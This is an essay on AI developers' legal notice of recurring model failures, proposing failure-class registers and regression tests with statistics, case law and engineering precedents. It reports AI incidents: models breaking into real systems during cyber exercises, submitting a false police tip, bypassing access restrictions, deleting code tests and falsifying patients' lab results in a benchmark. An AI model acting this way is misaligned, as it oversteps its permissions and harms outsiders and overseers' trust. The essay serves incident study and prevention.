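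Abungu responds to the related worry that broad categories would discourage useful innovation by noting that a careful developer can still win at the breach and proximate cause stages. This is true, but winning at trial is expensive. The hindsight objection seems decisive against a class as broad as "the model can be wrong" but fairly weak against one the developer could have described itself.

The threat of liability also gives developers a reason not to define a failure class in writing. Ramakrishnan warns that this threat can discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which would include a pattern across several complaints.

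### How software security separates flaws from types of flaw

For decades, software engineers have had to decide whether two problems are the same, and they keep two public lists to help. MITRE, a US nonprofit, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in 1999. Each entry describes one flaw in particular software. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. It affected versions 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f, and version 1.0.1g fixed it.

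MITRE's other list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes types of programming mistake found in all kinds of software. Heartbleed was an "out-of-bounds read", in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be using. A CVE entry usually gives the CWE type, so anyone can look up thousands of separate flaws caused by the same type of mistake.

Both lists have rules about breadth. Two flaws in a product normally get separate CVE entries if engineers can fix one without fixing the other. CWE types range from very general to very specific, and MITRE discourages using a general type when a more precise one fits. It discourages "improper input validation", for example, because that label, like the tag "medical" on a support ticket, covers so much that it reveals little about what went wrong.

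A known type of weakness can make a new flaw foreseeable. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the clothing company Guess of leaving its website open to "commonly known or reasonably foreseeable attacks". One such attack was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The Commission didn't need to show that anyone had attacked the site before, because the type of attack was well known. Guess settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

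A failure class falls between the kinds of entry on the two lists. It covers many incidents, as a CWE type covers many flaws, but it is specific to one developer's models. The comparison with software flaws is weakest for behaviour that occurs only some of the time. Heartbleed was present in one version of OpenSSL and absent from the next. But if a patch only makes a model's dangerous answers rarer, neither "affected" nor "fixed" accurately describes the new version, and later training could raise the rate again. Some software flaws also appear only occasionally, for instance when two processes run in the wrong order.

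In conventional software, engineers can often read the code to find out whether two flaws have the same cause, but with a language model they usually have to try a fix and measure how it affects each failure.

In 2024 MITRE added a type to its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for software that builds a language model's prompts in a way that lets a user's text pass for the developer's instructions. That mistake is in the software around the model. A model's tendency to recommend overdoses is harder to fit into the list.

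### How AI incident databases group failures

A popular AI system can fail thousands of times in much the same way. Giving each failure its own entry would swamp the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. To group such failures, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system.

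The other two complaints about version 1 look like variants of the first woman's. The man's injury may be another, depending on whether versions 1 and 3 are the same system and whether his bad answer had the same cause. He and the developer disagree on both points. The definition works for an editor tidying up a database, but a developer using it for failure classes would have to settle the cause before grouping any incidents. It's better to group incidents by what people can observe and investigate the cause afterwards.

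The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) classifies AI risks across the whole field into seven domains, divided into about two dozen narrower categories. The man's injury could go under "false or misleading information", "overreliance and unsafe use" or "lack of capability or robustness". These categories are useful for checking that a developer hasn't forgotten a whole area of risk, but they are too broad to show that it had notice of this particular risk.

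*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) uses much narrower categories. It examines records of several AI agents working together and identifies 14 ways they failed, such as losing track of the conversation or stopping too early. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between people applying the categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

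That level of agreement is high, but the annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions along the way. Support staff who had only read the definitions would probably agree less often. The categories also describe how a task went wrong but not who got hurt, so a developer would have to add harm to the definitions. It could still easily copy the method by asking two employees to sort the same 50 complaints separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague to show a court.

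### A rule for splitting and merging classes

A developer can define a failure class by its trigger, the behaviour and the likely harm, which it can usually see in a transcript or complaint. It should split a class when one fix would not address all its members, and merge two classes when one fix would address both and the likely harm is of the same kind.

No court has adopted this rule, but it fits how juries decide breach, because a fix is a precaution. If one fix would have prevented the bad answers to both the first woman and the man, her complaint gave the developer a reason to make it. If preventing his injury required a completely different fix, her complaint is much weaker evidence.

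The fix has to be a specific change that the developer can test. "Train a better model" is too broad, because it might improve everything and so would put every failure in one class. Until someone has tested a fix, similar incidents should stay together, because separating them wrongly can hide a pattern, while the risk of grouping them is some wasted testing. Splitting a class later doesn't take away any notice the developer already had. In the dosing case, engineers could add a program that checks every dose against the label. If the program stops the bad answers about both painkillers and sleeping tablets, those failures belong in one class.

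In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The trigger for this failure is a request for legal authority, the behaviour is citing a case that doesn't exist, and the harm is a sanction or a lost case. Invented citations in tax law and personal injury law belong in the same class because looking up every citation in a database of real cases would catch both. That lookup would miss a real case that the model describes wrongly. Catching that error requires checking what the court held, so it should have its own class.

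**Flattery that reinforces delusions.** A user might tell a chatbot over several weeks that he has found a secret code in the news, or that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot agrees and adds details. The harm is his worsening mental illness and whatever he does because of it. Both delusions belong in one class unless testing shows that they need different fixes. Overpraising a bad poem is also flattery, and changing a reward signal that favours agreeable replies might reduce both kinds. Overpraise should still be in a separate class because the likely harm is so different. The developer should record the connection, though, since a sudden rise in overpraised poems is a good reason to check how the model responds to delusions.

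**Agents exceeding their permissions.** van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. The trigger is a goal that is hard to reach by permitted means, and the behaviour is bypassing the restriction. Suppose one agent uses a password it found in a file and another exploits a bug in its test environment. The two security holes need separate entries, much as they would in the CVE list, because changing the password and repairing the bug are separate fixes. But neither fix changes the model's tendency to look for ways to bypass restrictions. If training against that tendency makes both kinds of attempt rarer, they belong in one failure class, and the developer had notice of it from the first attempt that its staff saw or should have seen. An agent that deletes a customer's files because an employee gave it permission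 to delete anything belongs in a different class, since it stayed within its permissions and the fix is to give it fewer.

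## Keeping a record of failure classes across versions

The developer in the dosing case had most of the information it needed, but once someone closed the ticket, the team building version 3 had no reason to look for it. A failure-class register is a developer's record of each failure class, the versions affected, the tests run and the fixes tried. Unlike a ticket, it stays in use after the version that failed is retired.

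### The procedure

1. Collect every report in one place, whether it comes from a user, an outside researcher, a failed test or a monitoring alert. Keep the date it arrived, the exact version and, if possible, the transcript.
2. Assign the report to a failure class by its trigger, behaviour and likely harm, or open a new class if none fits.
3. Name an owner. This person keeps the job when everyone else moves on to the next model, and can speak directly to whoever approves releases.
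4. Write a regression test, which is a fixed test that the developer runs on every new version to check whether a known failure has returned. Run it first on the version that failed. If that version passes, the test is no good.
5. List the versions affected, including old ones that business customers still use. "Not tested" and "not affected" are different answers.
6. Record the fix and its type, such as new training, a change to the system prompt or a separate safeguard.
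7. Set a closing condition before the results come in, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.
8. Keep running the test after closing the entry. If the failure returns, reopen the same entry, even if the cause looks different this time.

Suppose the developer had kept an entry for "recommends unsafe doses, late in long conversations, with a risk of overdose". A named engineer is responsible for it. The test consists of 2,000 simulated conversations of at least 80 messages, each ending with a question about one of 30 common medicines. A pharmacist has written down the safe answers. The entry closes when two versions in a row each give no more than one unsafe answer. The dates and figures in the table are invented.

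| Version | Reports | Unsafe answers in 2,000 | Kept from the previous version | Fix and its type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as released | Three complaints, the first on 3 March | 40 | Nothing; first version | None yet | Opened 10 March |
| 1, patched in April | None | 1 | Everything except the patch | Examples of careful answers (training); a line about medicines (system prompt) | Open |
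| 2, released in July | None | 0 | Weights, examples and system prompt | Nothing new | Closed; test still runs |
| 3, tested in October | None | 31 | Examples and reward signal, on a new pretraining run | Program that checks doses against the label (safeguard), not yet built | Reopened; release on hold |

Closing the entry in July was reasonable on these results, although zero unsafe answers in 2,000 doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Closing it did no damage because the test kept running, and the developer found the problem in October, before version 3 reached anyone. In the actual case, the developer could fill in the first row and the patch but little else, and the man's lawyers would ask about the empty cells.

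### What older industries require

Makers of medical devices have kept records like this for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on corrective and preventive action, known as CAPA, dates from the 1990s. It required manufacturers to search complaints, repair records and returned devices for the causes of defects, using statistics where necessary to detect recurring problems. They then had to investigate the cause, act to stop the problem coming back, and check that the action worked without harming the device. In February 2026 the agency replaced its own wording with an international standard, ISO 13485, which has much the same requirements. When a problem recurs, the manufacturer has to investigate again rather than just repeat the old fix, because the last action evidently didn't remove the cause.

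Quality engineers distinguish a correction from a corrective action. Replacing one patient's faulty pump is a correction, while redesigning the valve so that later pumps don't fail is a corrective action. Sending the first woman the right dose and an apology would have been a correction. Searching for the cause is harder to apply to AI models, because an engineer can cut open a valve but often can't say why a model's weights produce bad advice. Checking that the fix worked is easy to apply, because a developer can measure a failure rate without knowing the cause.

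A carmaker that finds a safety defect files a report with NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator. The report must explain how the recalled cars differ from similar cars that the company left out. It must also list the events that led to the decision, including the dates the company received complaints and warranty claims. Both requirements would suit an AI developer. The first would make it write down why version 3 does not share version 1's problem while someone still remembers. The developer might have to defend that judgment later, as Jaguar had to defend the starting point of its recall before a jury.

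If cars keep failing after a recall, NHTSA can investigate whether the remedy was adequate and order another. The 2023 defect report that persuaded Judge Bloom to stop comparing versions of Autopilot came with a recall, which Tesla carried out by software update. Such a recall is about as close as the car industry gets to patching a chatbot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

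Aerospace engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. The US military published a standard for such systems in 1985. Each failure in testing or use gets a report. Engineers analyze the failure and propose a fix, and a review board checks the result before anyone closes the report. A repeat failure is evidence that the fix didn't work, so it goes through the same process again.

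The space shuttle program had a tracking system of this kind, but it didn't prevent the loss of *Challenger*. Engineers had been finding damage to the rubber O-rings in the booster joints since 1981. In 1985 NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, which a manager then waived before each flight. On 23 January 1986 staff marked the problem as closed, even though no redesigned joint had flown. According to later testimony, this was a mistake. Five days later an O-ring failed and *Challenger* broke up. The mistaken entry probably made no difference, because the waivers had already rendered the constraint meaningless. An AI developer can copy the constraint, so that an open entry blocks a release unless a named executive signs a waiver and gives reasons. A second waiver for the same class should be much harder to get than the first.

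### What AI developers publish about repeated failures

Developers already publish some of what a register would contain in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. These often compare a model's failure rates with those of earlier models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A second test measured destructive behaviour in programming work. Testers wrote the beginning of the model's work for it, and Mythos Preview's rate was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

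These trends are encouraging, but the same model scored under 1% on one test of reckless behaviour and around 20% on another, so a failure rate means little unless you know which test produced it. The digest also compares Mythos Preview with a different predecessor for each failure, so readers can't use its figures to follow either failure across all three models.

Anthropic has also searched old logs for failures that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering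 material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and two of the others involved the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If someone had read the January log promptly, Anthropic would probably have had actual notice before those two models attacked anybody. Whether it had constructive notice depends on how thoroughly a reasonable developer reads its logs. A company that can search 481 million transcripts in September will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have searched a small fraction of them in February, though it might argue that the search only recently became affordable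 or accurate.

In the same assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to recklessness, which it describes as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, and partly to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. It had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, and it concluded that the incidents were not "categorically new failure modes". However, its tests before release had given no warning of anything this severe. A plaintiff would cite the earlier system cards as evidence of notice, and Anthropic would respond that its tests had not revealed the severity. A register can capture both the recurrence and the change in severity if it records how severe each incident was as well as its class.

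### Anthropic's review of actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts its examples into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic thought these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

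In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form for tips about the killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

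The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October by its own account, which is nine or ten days after the discovery. Faster reporting would have made little difference, but better monitoring might have caught the tip in July. A register should therefore record separately when an incident happened, when staff found it and when they told the people affected, so that readers can tell slow detection from slow reporting.

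The tip is also hard to classify. Anthropic explained most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. But it thought the model had written the tip only as example content, without meaning to mislead anyone. Fortune mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. If a tool that blocks unapproved form submissions would prevent both cases, they belong in one class for now, whatever the model was trying to do.

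Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tooling that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. It is also changing its training, though Bot Mutiny reports that the company acknowledges training alone isn't yet enough. The article also quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who found the disclosure encouraging but thought it showed the need for independent checks. Stosz has a point, because although the police could find the tip in the website's records, outsiders have no such way to check when Anthropic first noticed it.

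### Reports from outside the company

Users and independent researchers find failures that a developer's staff miss, but their reports often don't reach the right people. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, noted that software security had an established system for disclosing flaws while AI had only ad hoc arrangements. They proposed a similar system for AI, with an independent panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw.

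Two years later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by security agencies, incident databases and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to prove notice. If the first woman had reported the overdose advice she received on such a form, the developer might have known about a problem with "the chatbot" but been unable to record which version had it.

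Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. Their own system has six required fields and can send one report to many developers and databases at once. A developer that received a copy of a complaint about a rival's model would have actual notice that someone has alleged a problem, and a reason to test its own model.

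*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that a coordination center could route reports by tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive everything tagged "Llama 3.3". Such a tag helps with that version, but the team building its successor might never subscribe to it. Tagging reports by failure class as well would solve this, if developers could agree on the classes.

### How registers fail

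An organization can easily lose track of a repeated failure by changing how it classifies it. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed earlier losses of foam from that part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, which had to be resolved, but this time managers gave the loss a less serious label. Two flights later, foam from the same place made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and all seven astronauts died on the way home.

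AI developers constantly rename failure classes, often for good reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic first described the cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, after deciding it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. In October it used "persistence" for most of the website cases. A model that keeps trying to finish its task despite the harm sounds a lot like one that works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic may have good grounds for separating them, but a reader of the three reports can't tell whether they describe one failure class or two. A register should give each class a permanent number, and anyone who renames or splits a class should keep the old name in its entry and record the reason for the change.

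Replacing the test has a similar effect. Developers sometimes have to retire tests, because a model may have trained on the questions or every recent version may get a perfect score. But if version 1 failed 2% of the old test and version 3 fails 2% of a harder one, nobody knows whether version 3 is better. A developer that has kept its old models can solve this by running the new test on at least one of them too. Anthropic did something like this when it wrote a new test for biased reasoning and compared its production models on it, finding that the behaviour had generally declined.

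Another mistake is to record a system-prompt patch as a cure, when the tendency is still in the weights. The line about medicines affects only conversations that include it, and a pharmacy chain that builds its own app on version 1 will probably write its own system prompt without it. "Contained in the company's own app" would be an accurate status. "Contained" would also be accurate for Anthropic's decision to take its evaluations offline, which stops a model from reaching police websites during tests but doesn't change what it would do there.

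Large companies tend to keep user complaints and research findings in different systems. Suppose a researcher at the developer had charted, in an internal presentation, how accuracy on doses falls as conversations get longer, while the support team had three complaints about overdoses. Neither would have looked alarming alone, but together they describe the failure class almost exactly. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, though courts disagree about how far to combine fragments that different employees hold. Even a court that refused to combine them could find that a reasonable developer would have put them together.

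### The objection that a register creates evidence

A register would show what the company knew and when, so a cautious lawyer might advise against keeping one. In federal court, discovery covers any relevant material that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case, and the man's lawyers would ask for the dosing entry right away. Deleting the entry would be worse than handing it over, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic ones to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company.

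In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer about the overdoses must still answer questions about them. A separate rule, for work product, protects documents that a party prepares because it anticipates litigation. Capital One relied on that rule to withhold a report that its lawyers commissioned from a security firm after its 2019 data breach. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A register that engineers use to decide on releases has an even clearer business purpose, and copying a lawyer on every entry wouldn't change that. The developer should put facts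 and test results in the register, and ask for legal advice in a separate document.

Some companies have argued for a privilege covering honest self-criticism, but federal courts have mostly been unreceptive. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the minutes of a ship's routine safety meetings, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to hold such meetings, including avoiding lawsuits.

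Federal Rule of Evidence 407 does protect some safety work. If the developer adds a dose-checking program after the man's injury, he can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. He could use it for another purpose, such as showing that the program was feasible if the developer denied it. The rule covers only measures that would have made the injury less likely, and several federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't cover the investigation that led to them. California's version doesn't apply to strict liability claims, following *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The next user who gets hurt could also mention the dose checker at her trial, because it was added before her injury.

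The law gives federal accident investigators far more protection. A statute bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report from evidence in a damages suit resulting from a matter mentioned in the report. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* wanted to use the board's report on the earlier Brown crash, and argued that the bar covers only suits over the same accident. Judge Bloom rejected this argument in her order of 20 July because "matter" could just as easily mean the alleged design defect. She also refused to let them use only the report's factual passages, and she had already extended the bar to the board's safety recommendations. They could still use the separate factual reports that individual investigators write.

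She quoted another court's explanation that Congress wanted the board to speak freely, and that litigants would try to influence its reports if they could use them at trial. That reasoning would apply well to independent investigators of AI incidents, but the statute covers only the NTSB. If METR publishes a critical report on Anthropic's incidents, a plaintiff who wants to use it at trial would have to deal with hearsay and relevance, but no comparable law appears to bar it. The statute also doesn't protect a company's own files. In *Benavides*, the court excluded the board's conclusions, but Tesla's defect report and written admissions helped the plaintiffs.

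There is a reasonable case for Congress to protect some AI safety records too. In 2005, it created a privilege for certain reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient-safety organizations, but left ordinary medical records open to discovery. A similar law for AI might get developers to share more with one another, but until one passes, they have to assume that a jury may read the register.

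### Why not looking may also be careless

Without a register, the developer would still have the three complaints, the engineer's note about reproducing the problem and whatever people wrote in chat messages. The man's lawyers would put these in order themselves and leave out anything that helped the developer. The developer would also lack evidence of the care it took, such as the 2,000 test conversations with version 2 and the reasons for closing the entry.

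A developer that avoids learning about its model's failures can still be charged with constructive notice, since *Borel*, the asbestos case, requires manufacturers to test their own products. A deliberate policy of ignorance could be worse. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, and its standard requires both a belief that the fact probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mere disorganization wouldn't meet that standard, but an email telling staff not to test long conversations "for legal reasons" might.

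Directors have their own reason to want a record. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. In 2021 a judge let the case proceed on allegations that the board had no system of its own for monitoring airplane safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The claim belonged to the shareholders and the directors settled, so the case doesn't directly help an injured chatbot user. But it suggests that directors can face legal claims if they have no system for getting safety reports.

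The objection is strongest when a company keeps a register and then ignores it. If an executive signed a waiver to release version 3 despite the 31 unsafe answers in October, the register entry could support a claim for punitive damages.

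## Testing whether a new version still has an old failure

In the invented register, version 3 gave 31 unsafe answers in 2,000 test conversations, so the developer held the release. With a poor test, the developer would have released version 3 and wrongly recorded that the problem was gone.

### Building a test for the whole failure class

The developer can start with the original incident by giving the model the first woman's conversation up to her question about the painkiller and collecting a few hundred replies, since one safe reply might be luck. But her transcript contains two hours of version 1's answers, and version 3 might never have written them. The developer can instead have another model play the user and let a new conversation develop. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial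 ideas, with the model Kimi K2 playing the user for 20 turns. New conversations are more realistic but harder to compare, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

The variants come next, and they change the medicine, the wording, the user's reason for asking and the length of the conversation. The test also needs some short conversations, to check that length is the trigger. Length matters for other failures too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattery and posing as a substitute for human company, and found more of it in later turns. In the ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn, so a four-message test would have missed the later decline.

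The testers should hide some of the variants from everyone who trains the model. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld a set of longer conversations. Two models released that September, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest violation rates on both sets, so they probably hadn't just learned the public questions. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends adding a new set of cases at each update.

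The developer should write the grading rule before anyone sees the results. In the dosing case, a pharmacist could set a maximum safe dose for each medicine, and any recommendation above it would fail, even if the answer also suggested seeing a doctor. The developer should count refusals separately, because a model that refused to discuss medicines at all would otherwise get a perfect score.

The test also has to cover the product that people use. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Testing only one can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems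 by changing the system prompt on its own website, and was working on them in training for later models. A test run without that prompt could give a different result.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases, including past failures, whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes. Outside testers may not hear about such changes. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed.

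### What the numbers can establish

The register's counts of 40, 1, 0 and 31 were far enough apart to compare without a statistical test. Suppose instead that the old version fails 30 of 1,000 trials and the new one fails 18 of 1,000. The failure rate has fallen from 3% to 1.8%, and the developer wants to report a 40% improvement.

To check whether luck could explain the difference, start by assuming that both versions have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is 48 failures in 2,000 trials, or 2.4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such samples typically varies by chance, is

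√(0.024 × 0.976 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0068.

The observed gap is 0.012. Dividing it by the standard error gives a z score of about 1.75, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. If the versions were equally bad, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 8% of the time. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 5%, so the developer hasn't established an improvement.

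The results don't show that the patch was useless either, because they are compatible with anything from a drop of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of about 0.1. If the true rates are 3% and 1.8%, the developer would need about 2,550 trials per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer failures require more trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

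The man injured by version 3 could show that the failure persisted with the 18 unsafe answers alone. This comparison matters more to the developer, which wants to argue that its patch was a reasonable response.

If a test finds no failures, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, which is three divided by the number of trials. After 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If users have 10 million long conversations about medicines, like those in the test, up to 10,000 could contain an unsafe dose, so the developer also has to estimate how many such conversations users have. "Below about 0.1% in this test" is a more accurate entry for the register than "fixed".

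### Why related prompts count for less

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios, each worded 30 ways. A model that answers one question about sleeping tablets safely will probably answer most rewordings of it safely too. In the extreme case, all 30 wordings of a scenario get the same result, and the developer has only 100 independent trials. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.1%.

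Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and found that the similarity among them made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. If the variance tripled, the test would need about 7,650 trials per version instead of 2,550.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found no serious violations by Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs. Those runs covered only 40 scenarios, each in two versions, so the paper puts the upper limit on the rate of serious violations at 8.81%, about twice what 80 independent runs would have given. A developer with money for more testing should usually spend it on new scenarios rather than new wordings of old ones.

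### How behaviour changes between versions

Li and colleagues built a test of whether AI agents break rules to meet a target. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One model rewrote the lab results of the other 25 patients so they would qualify.

Researchers ran nine pairs of old and new models through the same scenarios. The rate of serious violations fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

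Grok, though, improved more than any other family on the social behaviour that Huang and colleagues measured. Grok-3 violated 67.3% of checks, and Grok-4.7, 19 months later, violated 13.8%. Claude Opus barely changed between February and September 2026. The two studies didn't compare the same versions of Grok, but they suggest that progress on one class of failure is poor evidence of progress on another.

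*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that across several generations of Llama and Qwen models, the tendency to refuse or comply varied less within a family than between families. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often in newer GPT and Claude models and less often in newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Both findings can be true because a new model can resemble its predecessor more than its rivals and still be noticeably worse. Stability within a family helps a plaintiff argue that a developer should have expected an old failure to return.

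A failure can also appear in one version and be gone in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tested whether models keep the small tests that programmers write alongside their code. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 deleted them from Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Claude Haiku 3 kept every test of a type used in Python, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

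An average score can hide such changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it fail on questions it used to get right, and that no single warning sign predicts which ones. *RADE* proposes measuring how often two versions give different types of response to the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. This is an easy way to choose cases for inspection, but it would miss the dosing failure, because version 2 recommending a safe dose and version 3 recommending an overdose would both count as answering.

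### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model was tested with internet access and with the safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

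In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported a replay of the incident in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers resumed the exercise from a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 225 of these continuations on each model. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked separately it usually answered that this would harm a real person. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

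The institute also tested for the whole class of failures, using 100 invented scenarios in which a model faced a difficult cybersecurity task and could attack an outsider to make progress on it. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of such an attack.

| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
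| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

The fall from 60% to 1% is far too large to be due to chance. The observed rate for Opus 5.5 was zero, but by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 1% if all 300 runs were independent, or 3% if only the 100 scenarios were.

Opus 4.8's rate may be an underestimate, because it reached its context limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-5.5's zero is also weak evidence of good behaviour. When it didn't complete an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with the same tendencies as GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles.

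Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" in its own behaviour tests. That rating covered behaviour overall, so it doesn't contradict the institute's figures. But Mythos 5's rate for this class of failure was more than seven times Opus 4.8's, which shows that models with similar overall ratings can still differ widely on one kind of failure.

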